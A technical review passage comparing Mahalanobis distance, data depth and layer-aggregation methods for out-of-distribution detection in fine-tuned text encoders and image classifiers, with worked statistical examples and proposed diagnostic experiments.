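Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on four datasets: 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics), TREC (questions of six types), and IMDB and SST2 (positive and negative film reviews). For each classifier, the OOD texts came from the other three datasets and four further collections. They trained each classifier with three random seeds and tested it at several stages of fine-tuning. The table gives averages over 1,440 configurations. FPR95 here is the share of ID texts wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts.

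| Features | Mahalanobis AUROC | IRW AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | IRW FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% | 19.8% | 37.8% |
| All layers concatenated | 90.4% | 96.1% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
| All layers averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% | 40.2% | 15.4% |
| Logits | 71.7% | 82.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% |
| Last layer with logits, version 1 | 81.7% | 95.5% | 73.4% | 23.5% |
| Last layer with logits, version 2 | 83.6% | 95.9% | 81.5% | 15.5% |

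The paper does not define the two versions that combine the last layer with the logits.

On the last layer, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher average AUROC than IRW depth and raised about half as many false alarms. Combining layers put IRW depth ahead in AUROC on BERT and DistilBERT, and widened its lead on RoBERTa, where it was already ahead on the last layer with 93.8% against 91.7%. Averaging lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 15.4 points on BERT, 14.1 on DistilBERT and 8.9 on RoBERTa, and raised that of IRW depth by 4.8, 6.1 and 2.5.

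Results varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 15.3 AUROC points across configurations for Mahalanobis distance on averaged layers. Many configurations also share a network or a dataset, so they amount to far fewer than 1,440 independent tests. The results also depended on the stage of training. On RoBERTa, last-layer Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

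Colombo and colleagues give the Gaussian assumption as a possible reason in a single sentence. Their appendix breaks the results down by dataset, encoder and training step but includes no test of normality.

### A larger benchmark with conflicting results

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* repeated the comparison on a benchmark called MILTOOD-C, which has about 180 pairs of training and OOD datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes. The encoders were again versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The benchmark also includes a cosine score, which is the highest cosine similarity between a new text's vector and any training text's vector. This nearest-neighbour score compares only the directions of vectors, so it needs no covariance matrix.

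| What the detector uses | Mahalanobis | Cosine | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 92% | 92% | 66% |
| Layers averaged | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Logits | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Mean of the layers' scores | 74% | 93% | 84% |
| Median of the layers' scores | 75% | 92% | 82% |
| Isolation forest on the layers' scores | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| IRW depth on the layers' scores | 81% | 99% | 82% |
| Best single layer, chosen using OOD data | 95% | 97% | 90% |

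The figures are average AUROCs. In the isolation forest and IRW depth rows near the bottom, the detector treats a text's layer scores as a new feature vector and measures how unusual that vector is.

Mahalanobis distance again did worse on averaged layers (80%) than on the last layer (92%), but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 92% seems to cover English alone, while the 80% covers English, French, German and Spanish. The appendix gives last-layer results only for English, and for all three scores their average equals the last-layer average in the main results. Mahalanobis distance generally did better in English than in the other languages.

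Other tables in the appendix give the last-layer and averaged results for each training dataset. Averaging them within each language, with equal weight for each dataset, gives these AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance:

| Language | Last layer | Layers averaged | Mean of the layers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 9 datasets | 79.6% | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| French, 7 datasets | 80.6% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
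| German, 4 datasets | 81.8% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Spanish, 4 datasets | 76.8% | 70.5% | 57.8% |

By these figures, averaging the layers did not lower performance in English but lowered it by about 6 to 12 points in the other languages. However, this breakdown gives an English last-layer average of 80%, not the earlier 92%, and the few English datasets it leaves out cannot explain the difference. Another set of tables, sorted by OOD dataset, has averages near 50% for methods that average about 90% when sorted by training dataset, though both should average the same pairs. The benchmark's exact figures are therefore unreliable.

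### Why IRW depth did so badly on the larger benchmark

IRW depth had the best result in 2022 but the worst last-layer result on MILTOOD-C. A likely reason is an error in how the detector combined the per-class scores. Depth is high for normal inputs, so a detector should keep the highest depth over the classes, just as a distance-based detector keeps the lowest distance. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* defines its IRW score as the depth, without changing its sign, and then takes the minimum over classes.

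Suppose we measure distance from each of two class means in multiples of that class's typical spread. An ID text is at distance 1 from its own class and 5 from the other, while an OOD text is at distance 3 from both. The approximation arctan(1/r)/π, where r is the distance, gives the ID text depths of 0.25 and 0.06, and the OOD text a depth of 0.10 in each class. The ID text correctly ranks as more central if we score each text by its highest depth, but the OOD text does if we use the lowest.

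The paper's definitions also reject texts with high scores, so the two mistakes partly cancel. In this example the detector would reject the OOD text, but only because the ID text is further from the class it does not belong to. Such a detector can do better than chance without measuring how normal a text is.

Two patterns in the appendix support this reading. First, when the detector took the minimum over both layers and classes, IRW depth had an AUROC of exactly 50%, with no variation, in all four languages. This happens if every text gets the same score. Depth is never below 0, and it is 0 at any layer where all texts have the same vector, such as the start marker's embedding before the first layer, so one such layer makes the minimum 0 for every text. Second, taking the maximum over layers gave 84% in English, for example. If the sign were reversed, 0 would be the highest possible score,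 and the maximum would have been constant instead of the minimum.

The other pattern appears in a 50-class version of TREC, where IRW depth also scored exactly 50% on the last layer and on averaged layers. If a class has only one training text, every input has a depth of zero in that class, because the text can only fall on one side of the input and the other side is empty. The minimum over classes is then zero for every input, but that class would not affect the maximum.

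Confirming the error would require checking the code. Colombo and colleagues avoid the problem by using the depth for the predicted class. On the six-class version of TREC, their detector reached 97.6% with averaged layers, compared with 72% on MILTOOD-C, although some of the OOD datasets differed. The low IRW figures on MILTOOD-C are therefore weak evidence against depth.

### Was the covariance poorly estimated?

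Colombo and colleagues compare each text with the training texts of its predicted class, so by their formula each class has its own covariance matrix. The table shows the average number of training texts per class alongside detection results. The depth figures are for TRUSTED, which averages layers.

| Training dataset | Texts | Texts per class | Mahalanobis, last layer | Depth, averaged layers | Softmax confidence |
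|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 4,907 | 818 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 15,056 | 753 | 97.6% | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| IMDB | 22,500 | 11,250 | 93.3% | 98.6% | 89.7% |
| SST2 | 67,349 | 33,675 | 86.3% | 93.8% | 81.2% |

Mahalanobis distance did best on TREC and 20 Newsgroups, where a shortage of texts should have hurt it most, which suggests that the shortage was not the main problem. The last layer has 768 features, so an average class in 20 Newsgroups has too few texts for an invertible covariance matrix, and one in TREC has barely enough. For Gaussian features, sampling error would remove about three quarters of the standardised gap between ID and OOD scores at TREC's average class size, but only about 1% at SST2's.

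The datasets also differ in difficulty, as the softmax results show. IMDB and SST2 each served as OOD data for the other, although both contain film reviews. Comparing the two detectors on the same dataset partly corrects for differences in difficulty. Mahalanobis distance was 1.4 points ahead of depth on TREC, but behind it by 0.8 points on 20 Newsgroups, 5.3 on IMDB and 7.5 on SST2. This is again the opposite of the pattern expected from a shortage of texts. However, the two detectors differ in both the score and the layers they use, and the paper gives no results by dataset for Mahalanobis distance on combined layers.

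SST2 also has fewer independent samples than training texts, because most of those texts are overlapping phrases cut from sentences. Its test texts are whole sentences, so normal test texts differ somewhat from the training data. This difference could raise their D² even if the covariance of the phrases were known exactly.

The results for combined layers are stronger evidence against sampling error. Averaging layers makes the covariance no harder to estimate, yet it lowered the performance of Mahalanobis distance by 12.6 points, compared with only 3.4 for concatenation, which makes estimation far harder. DistilBERT has six layers, half as many as the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so its concatenated vector is half as long. Yet it lost 4.9 points, more than BERT (3.7) or RoBERTa (1.9).

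Sampling error could still explain the loss from concatenation. The concatenated vector has 9,216 features, and an average class in TREC or 20 Newsgroups has less than a tenth of the texts needed for an invertible covariance matrix. Colombo and colleagues describe no regularisation that would deal with this.

### Do the other layers carry too little signal?

The averaged vectors evidently contain useful information about whether a text is OOD that Mahalanobis distance does not use, since averaging layers improved other scores. It raised the AUROC of IRW depth from 92.6% to 97.0% in the 2022 experiments. In the MILTOOD-C breakdown by training dataset, it raised the AUROC of the cosine score in all four languages, by about 2 to 9 points. These gains count against the explanation that earlier layers contain little information about OOD status and mostly add noise when combined with the last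 layer.

A layer can still help with one kind of OOD input and hurt with another. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* also tested a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR images. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer alone had an AUROC between 93.6% and 99.2% on ten OOD datasets, and the paper concludes that combining layers was of little use. But applying an isolation forest to the layers' Mahalanobis scores improved the result on nine of the ten datasets, raising AUROC from 96.0% to 99.3% for house numbers. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are probably the closest to the training images, AUROC fell from 96.0% to 80.4%. This would make sense if the early layers respond to visual differences such as texture, and mostly add noise when only the subject of the picture differs.

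### What the logits reveal

Combining the logits with the last layer adds few features, since these classifiers have between 2 and 20 classes. But Mahalanobis distance lost 12.1 points in one version and 10.2 in the other. This loss is hard to attribute to the shape of the distribution.

It is unclear whether the logits are a linear function of the features. The appendix labels the Mahalanobis features "Pooled". In standard BERT code, the pooler applies a linear map and then a tanh function to the start marker's vector, and the logits are a linear function of the pooler's output. If the detector used that output, appending the logits would not change a correctly computed D². If it used the start marker's vector before pooling, the tanh makes the logits a nonlinear function of the features, so appending them could increase D².

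Even then, appending the logits should add little to D². The added term is non-negative and averages at most the number of logits over the texts used to fit the covariance. In a two-class model that average is at most 2, so by Markov's inequality the term exceeds 20 for at most 10% of those texts. For comparison, D² has a standard deviation of 39 for Gaussian data with 768 features. If a Gaussian last layer had an AUROC of 93.8%, adding 20 uninformative features would lower the AUROC by about 0.2 points.

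The more likely cause is numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix. In a two-class model, training pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so one ends up close to the negative of the other. The covariance matrix can then be nearly singular even if neither logit is a linear function of the features. If the same code inverted the matrices for combined layers, numerical errors may have affected those results too.

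Mahalanobis distance can do much worse than IRW depth even when no hidden layers are combined. On the logits alone, it was 10.7 points behind. The logits provide at most 20 features, so each class usually has plenty of texts for estimating the covariance. Whitening may be responsible, because it enlarges the small difference between one logit and the negative of the other until it counts as much as the main direction. IRW depth gives that difference little weight.

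### Whitening alone can reproduce the pattern

IRW depth ranks inputs roughly as Euclidean distance does, without the whitening that Mahalanobis distance applies. A Gaussian example shows that this difference is enough to produce results like those in the 2022 experiments, even when the covariance matrix is known exactly.

Suppose a class has 768 independent Gaussian features, 120 with variance 1 and 648 with variance 0.1. OOD inputs have the same covariance but a different mean. Let λ be the squared length of the difference in means after whitening. ID inputs have an average D² of 768 and a variance of 2 × 768, while OOD inputs have an average of 768 + λ and a variance of 2 × 768 + 4λ. With a normal approximation,

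AUROC ≈ Φ(λ/√(4 × 768 + 4λ)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A similar calculation for Euclidean distance uses the original variances. The next table splits λ between the large-variance and small-variance features.

| Features | λ from large-variance features | λ from small-variance features | Mahalanobis AUROC | Euclidean AUROC, and so roughly IRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
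| Last layer | 30 | 60 | 94% | 92% |
| Averaged layers | 50 | 0 | 81% | 97% |

In the last layer, most of the signal is in the small-variance features, which whitening scales up. After the layers are averaged, all of the signal is in the large-variance features, and Mahalanobis distance adds noise from 648 features that carry no signal.

The values of λ were chosen to match the reported averages, so the match is not evidence that text encoders behave this way. The example shows only that neither non-Gaussian features nor a poor covariance estimate is necessary to produce those averages.

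Averaging layers could plausibly move the signal to different directions. Fine-tuning tends to pull ID texts close to their class means in the last layer, which leaves directions with little variation where OOD texts can stand out. Earlier layers still vary with properties such as topic and length, so including them could add variation among ID texts along those directions. Differences that persist through many layers would survive the averaging. Colombo and colleagues did not measure where the signal lies, so this explanation remains untested.

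### How non-Gaussian features could contribute

A non-Gaussian shape could explain the 2022 pattern only if it harmed Mahalanobis distance much more than IRW depth. Many departures from a Gaussian would harm both. Examples are classes made up of separate clusters and normal texts with unusually long feature vectors.

Rare but large deviations in low-variance directions can give a few normal texts extremely high scores, because whitening enlarges the deviations and D² squares them. They barely change IRW depth, because they have little effect on a text's position along most random directions. If such deviations occur, the non-Gaussian shape and the whitening would both contribute to the problem, and removing either could improve detection.

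The MILTOOD-C results for the mean of the layers' scores also count against the idea that the joint distribution causes the problem. This method computes D² at each layer and averages the results, so it needs neither a Gaussian model nor a covariance matrix for the combined features. In the breakdown by training dataset, it did worse in every language than averaging the features. The features of individual layers may be non-Gaussian, and a few layers with very large scores may dominate the mean. But combining layers can evidently worsen Mahalanobis detection without any assumption about their joint distribution.

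The evidence points most strongly to whitening as the cause of the loss from averaging. Sampling error is a credible cause of the smaller loss from concatenation, and numerical problems probably explain the loss from adding logits. The Gaussian assumption could contribute to all three losses, but the published results can be explained without it.

### How far the results extend to newer models

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and both studies fine-tuned them for classification. The results may not carry over to large generative models. The layers of those models often differ much more in scale, so a plain average gives more weight to the later ones.

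Mahalanobis++ (2025), MahaVar (2026) and ReMaD (2026), the recent work on Mahalanobis detectors for image models, all use a single layer, so they do not settle the question either. A direct comparison would require applying their changes to one layer and to combined layers of the same network.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest control is Euclidean distance from the predicted class's mean, computed on the averaged vectors. If it also reaches about 97%, the advantage of IRW depth comes mostly from leaving out the whitening.

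Another test would compare D² with affine-invariant IRW depth, which includes whitening. With enough random directions, a large difference between their results would point to a non-elliptical shape. Colombo and colleagues cite the paper that introduced this depth but report no results for it.

One could measure the effect of sampling error by keeping the network fixed and estimating the covariance from 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 SST2 texts per class, with and without shrinkage. If AUROC on averaged layers levels off far below the last-layer result, more data will not close the gap.

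The average D² of held-out texts is another check. Gaussian theory predicts about 824 for IMDB, with 11,250 texts per class and 768 features. Histograms by Colombo and colleagues show Mahalanobis scores for an IMDB classifier at five stages of training, and at four of them the lowest number marked on the axis is 4,000. The axis doesn't show the average for ID texts, but if that average were anywhere near 4,000, the fitted covariance would describe new texts poorly.

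Synthetic data can isolate the effect of shape:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of each ID class and of an OOD dataset, once for the last layer and once for the averaged layers.
2. Draw Gaussian vectors with the same means and covariances, in the same numbers as the real texts.
3. Compute Mahalanobis distance with a covariance estimated from the synthetic training vectors, then again with the exact covariance that generated them.
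4. Compare the loss of AUROC between the last layer and the averaged layers with the loss on real features.

SST2 and MNLI would be a good pair because SST2 has the most training texts and MNLI is the largest of the four additional OOD collections, with 19,643 texts. The table gives the expected change in AUROC from the last layer to the averaged layers if a single cause were responsible.

| Test | Whitening | Non-Gaussian shape | Covariance estimate |
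|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, real features | No fall | Depends on the shape | No fall |
| Affine-invariant depth, real features | Fall | May not fall | Fall |
| Mahalanobis, synthetic data, estimated covariance | Fall | No fall | Fall |
| Mahalanobis, synthetic data, exact covariance | Fall | No fall | No fall |

The two synthetic tests are enough to distinguish the three causes. If several causes act together, the loss will shrink from one test to the next instead of disappearing. The difference in loss between the real features and the synthetic data with an estimated covariance then measures the effect of shape, and the difference between the two synthetic tests measures the effect of estimation.

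## Combining scores instead of features

A detector that combines scores fits a separate Gaussian to each layer, so it doesn't need to model how the layers vary together. For the 12 layers of BERT-base, it estimates about 3.5 million distinct covariance entries, compared with 42.5 million for the concatenated vector. Estimating each layer's matrix requires no more training inputs than it would in a single-layer detector.

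### A weighted sum of distances

Lee and colleagues combined layers this way in their full detector. At the end of each block of an image network, they average every channel over the picture, which gives one feature vector per block. They compute the squared distance D_l² from the nearest class mean at each block l and add the results (apart from a change of sign):

S(x) = α₁D₁²(x) + α₂D₂²(x) + … + α_LD_L²(x).

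The weights α come from a logistic regression that uses the L distances to predict whether an input is OOD. Fitting it requires both in-distribution and OOD examples. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the training distribution and 1,000 from the same OOD dataset they then tested the detector on.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, the last layer alone rejected 54.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The weighted sum rejected 91.5%, and AUROC rose from 93.9% to 98.4%. This gain overlaps with the gain from the pixel shift described earlier, which rejected 92.3% of OOD images by itself and 96.4% when combined with the weighted sum.

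If all weights are 1 and every layer picks the same class, the summed score S equals the D² of the concatenated features with the covariances between layers set to zero. This is the right model for independent Gaussian layers, but the sum can also work as a score when the layers are dependent or not Gaussian.

The regression gives uninformative layers weights near zero, which Lee and colleagues argue protects the detector from them. But a layer that doesn't help on the validation images may be the one that would detect a different kind of OOD input. To avoid using OOD data, they also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are ID images with small pixel changes that fool the classifier. Averaged over their 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, the share of OOD images rejected fell from 94.7% to 86.2%. The change was under 5 points in 13 of the 18, but for a ResNet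 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. They tuned the size of the pixel shift on the same adversarial images, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted such weights on one OOD dataset at a time. The regression gave more weight to early layers for some shifts in microscope images of tissue, to middle layers for video from inside the body, and to late layers for ImageNet. The weights differed even between two OOD datasets that both resemble ImageNet. Over three medical tasks, the weighted sum had a mean AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 83.5% for the last layer alone. On ImageNet, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 54.4%, compared with 89.8% for the last layer.

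### Putting the layers on one scale

Logistic regression also corrects for differences in scale between layers. Summing raw D² values without fitted weights works poorly because their size and spread depend on the number of features and the heaviness of the tails.

Suppose one layer has 64 Gaussian features and another has 512. For ID inputs, D² is about 64 ± 11 at the first and 512 ± 32 at the second. An OOD input with a D² of 98 at the small layer is three standard deviations above average. If its D² at the large layer is average and the layers are independent, the sum is only one standard deviation above average, because most of the sum's variation comes from the large layer.

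The tail weight of a layer's features can matter even more than the layer's width. If the 64 features instead follow a multivariate t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, D² still averages 64, but its standard deviation is 93. The small layer then contributes almost three times as much variation as the large one.

One remedy is to standardise each layer's D² by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training data. However, training inputs lie closer to the fitted means than new inputs do, by an amount that differs between layers. The standard deviation also depends strongly on a few extreme inputs, and its population value is infinite if the features follow a t distribution with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom.

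### P-values and Fisher's method

Ranks avoid both the differences in scale and the sensitivity to extreme values. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, convert each layer's score into a p-value, q_l, which is roughly the share of training inputs of the same class with a score at least as extreme. A p-value of 0.05 has the same meaning at a layer with 64 features as at one with 512. They combine the layers with Fisher's statistic,

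T = −2(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_L).

If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, T has a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. For example, three independent layers with p-values of 0.05, each mild evidence that the input is out-of-distribution, give T = 17.97. A chi-squared variable with 6 degrees of freedom exceeds this value with probability 0.006, so the combined evidence is strong.

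But if the three layers carry the same information, their p-values are always equal, and T exceeds 17.97 exactly when that shared p-value is below 0.05. The correct combined p-value is therefore 0.05, about eight times the chi-squared result. The error grows with the number of layers. With 12 identical layers, a chi-squared threshold meant to flag 5% of normal inputs would flag about 22%.

Real layers fall between these extremes. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers in a ResNet-34, and even between distant layers in a DenseNet. They therefore compute a conformal p-value by comparing the new input's T with the T values of held-out normal inputs, instead of using the chi-squared distribution. Where the layers repeat one another, about 5% of held-out inputs have a T above 17.97, so an input with that T correctly gets a p-value of 0.05. The p-values at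 individual layers can come from training data and be somewhat wrong, because the final comparison corrects for that.

The guarantee applies within a class, but the class of a new input is unknown. Haroush and colleagues offer two solutions. A detector can compute a p-value for every class and use the largest, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target. Alternatively, it can use only the p-value for the predicted class, but misclassified inputs may then add false alarms. With 95% classification accuracy and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%.

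Recalibration corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't change how T ranks inputs, so AUROC stays the same. Correlation between layers still makes detection harder, because it increases the spread of T among normal inputs. For 12 independent layers, T has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 7. If the terms in the sum have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 18. Haroush and colleagues tried to reduce this spread by grouping weakly correlated layers and combining the groups in a second step, but detection improved only marginally.

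Fisher's method is also weak when an anomaly appears at only one layer. With 500 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so one layer can add at most 12.4 to T, compared with an average of 2. That raises T by 1.5 standard deviations if the 12 layers are independent, but by only 0.6 with the correlations above. The Simes test suits this case better. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the i-th smallest by L/i, and takes the lowest result, which is at most 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 when one layer has the smallest possible p-value.

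*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers (2020)* compares Fisher's method with the harmonic mean of the p-values, which is designed for dependent tests. Three p-values of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.05, so agreement between layers does not lower the combined value. For p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.003, while Fisher's method gives 0.011.

In the benchmark of Haroush and colleagues, combining layers with Fisher's method rejected 96.4% of OOD images, slightly more than the 95.3% rejected with the Simes test. They take this as a sign that abnormality tends to spread through the network. This may not hold for subtler anomalies, because their main OOD datasets, such as house numbers and photographs of scenes, differ clearly from the training images in most cases.

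### Mahalanobis distance with p-values

The 96.4% comes from a score based on extreme values in individual channels, with no covariance matrix. Haroush and colleagues also applied the same steps to Mahalanobis distance, with either a tied covariance or a separate one for each class. They repeated both versions with a random quarter of each layer's channels. The table gives the average share of OOD images rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, grouped by training data.

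| Covariance | CIFAR-10 or SVHN, 12 tests | CIFAR-100, 6 tests | All 18 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, all channels | 92.6% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Per class, all channels | 93.3% | 35.9% | 74.2% |
| Tied, 25% of channels | 93.8% | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Per class, 25% of channels | 94.5% | 73.7% | 87.5% |

Using a separate covariance for each class did slightly better where each class has thousands of training images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, fewer than the 512 channels in the last layers of the ResNet-34, so those covariance matrices have no inverse. On that network, the per-class detector rejected no OOD images in any of the three CIFAR-100 tests. Using a quarter of the channels recovered most of the lost performance, so the cause was mainly a shortage of samples.

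Dropping channels also helped the tied version. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the ResNet's result rose from 67.4% to 84.1%. Sampling error can't account for this gain, because 50,000 images are ample for 512 features. A more likely reason is that removing channels changes which low-variance directions whitening enlarges. The 25% rate was the best of several tried, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

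Haroush and colleagues' tied version scores 2.8 points above the 83.9% they report for Lee and colleagues' detector without OOD tuning, and it does so without shifting the test image's pixels. The gain is only half a point over the 86.2% average of the figures that Lee and colleagues published. Here, p-values help more by controlling the false-alarm rate without OOD data than by improving detection.

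### Different anomalies at different depths

Any fixed weighting of layers assumes something about which layers will reveal anomalies. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested this by adding a grey square or a white ring to chest X-rays and computing Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a ResNet-18. Detection of the two shapes peaked at different depths, and the weights that worked best for one worsened detection of the other.

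The same result held for real anomalies. One network was trained on X-rays without medical devices and then tested on X-rays of patients with pacemakers. Another was trained on men's X-rays and then tested on women's. The table gives AUROC.

| Where the detector measures distance | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
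| Best single layer, chosen using OOD data | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Removing one layer from an unweighted sum of raw distances raised AUROC by 6 to 7 points. This is consistent with the problem of scale, since one layer with large, uninformative distances can dominate the sum.

Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that a detector should not reduce all layers to one score. They divide the network into four branches, then standardise and add up the distances within each branch. The detector flags an input if any branch's total exceeds that branch's threshold. With both anomalies in the test, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single sum with optimised weights. They chose the thresholds using the same kinds of anomaly as in the test, so the 71.4% is an upper bound.

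P-values make it possible to set several thresholds without OOD data. If four independent detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 18.5%. Multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four before comparing it with 0.05 keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, however the detectors depend on each other.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* also found that the best layer differs between types of shift. It computed an energy score, which is normally higher for OOD inputs, at each layer of a ResNet-18. At some layers that separated OOD from in-distribution inputs well, the OOD inputs had lower energy. Adding scores from these layers to the others would cancel evidence that an input is OOD. A two-sided p-value avoids this because it counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high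 ones. Haroush and colleagues use two-sided p-values for individual channels, and the same idea would let a Mahalanobis detector catch inputs whose D² is unusually small, such as those with very short feature vectors.

Adding layers does not always help. *Mysteries of the Deep (2025)* found only marginal and inconsistent gains from replacing the final layer with a single intermediate one, so its combined score always includes the final layer. Haroush and colleagues' channel-based detector was worse than softmax confidence at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which also suggests that early layers mostly add noise when images differ only in their subject.

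### What separate scores miss

An input can have normal features at every layer, but in a combination that no training input has. In the earlier example of two layers with one feature each, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a D² of 1 at each layer, so any method of combining the two scores gives both points the same result. If the features are concatenated first, D² is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1).

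*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main argument against adding scores. It splits the joint D² into within-layer terms and a between-layer term. In the example, the within-layer terms add up to 10.5 for both points. The between-layer term is −9.5 for (1, 1), which follows the usual pattern, and +9.5 for (1, −1), which breaks it.

A second anomaly detector, run on the vector of layer scores, can recover part of this information. Suppose the scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9 among normal inputs. An input that scores one standard deviation above average at one layer and one below at the other has an ordinary sum, but its pair of scores has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20. The second detector still cannot separate (1, 1) from (1, −1) in the previous example, because both have the same pair of scores.

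The second step needs little data, because the covariance matrix of the scores has only 78 distinct entries for 12 layers. But the scores must come from held-out inputs. Training inputs get scores that are too low, so a detector fitted to those scores could flag every new input as unusual.

The choice of second detector determines which unusual combinations of layer scores can be detected. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers (2021)* applies a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, to the Mahalanobis distances from a text encoder's layers. Its boundary is linear, so it still computes a weighted sum. This removes the need for OOD data to choose the weights, but does little to detect unusual combinations. An isolation forest splits on one score at a time, so it is also poor at detecting scores that break their usual correlations.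 Its large advantage over a plain mean of Mahalanobis scores on the MILTOOD-C text benchmark may therefore come mostly from being unaffected by each layer's scale. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* computes p-values for pairs of layers as well as for single layers.

### Recent detectors that merge features again

Several detectors from 2026 return to a joint model of the features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) concatenates the features of an early and a late stage of a ResNet-18 and computes one distance. It calls this "multi-scale Mahalanobis", a name that might suggest a combination of scores. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the full system had an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 92.7% for a version with only the late stage.

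That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the second layer. The late-stage version appears to have kept a training penalty that the best version drops. When both versions keep the penalty, the figures are 93.7% and 92.7%, and repeated training runs of the two-layer version varied by about 0.9 points. The system also passes its distance through a small network trained partly on house numbers, one of the three OOD test sets.

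Krumpl and colleagues offer stronger evidence. Their detector, PRISM, scales each layer's vector to unit length, concatenates the vectors and keeps the 512 largest principal components. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those components by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. Across natural, medical and industrial images, the Mahalanobis part alone had an average AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 88.4% for Mahalanobis++ on the last layer. On the medical tasks, the full detector reached 94.9%, below the 98.4% of the weighted sum tuned on OOD data. On an OOD dataset chosen to resemble ImageNet, it reached 68.8%, compared with 75.5% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

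Hossain and colleagues' MM++ adds only one earlier layer to the last. It picks the layer where the variance most abruptly becomes concentrated in fewer directions, scales the feature vectors from both layers to unit length, and estimates their joint covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Across 33 networks, MM++ had a mean AUROC of 76.0% on four sets of altered or newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes, compared with 73.5% for Mahalanobis++. The benefit depended on the kind of anomaly. With one EVA02 transformer, AUROC rose from 75.2% to 89.3% on artificially corrupted pictures but fell from 88.4% to 82.1% on NINCO, which contains pictures of unfamiliar objects.

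They also compared MM++ with X-Mahalanobis, a 2025 detector that they describe as adding the distances from each layer. The two performed similarly on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, and X-Mahalanobis did better on the standard version. This is weak evidence about whether combining scores works better than combining features, because X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the classifier. It may also mix features itself, since it requires layers of equal width and a sum of distances would not.

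The most informative test in *MM++* changes only how the covariance matrix is inverted. For a vision transformer and corrupted images, Mahalanobis++ on the last layer had an AUROC of 74.9%. Concatenating two layers raised this to 76.1% with a pseudo-inverse and 84.4% with shrinkage. Shrinkage more likely helps by limiting how much whitening enlarges directions of very low variance than by reducing sampling error, which should already be small with about 116,000 training images for 1,536 features.
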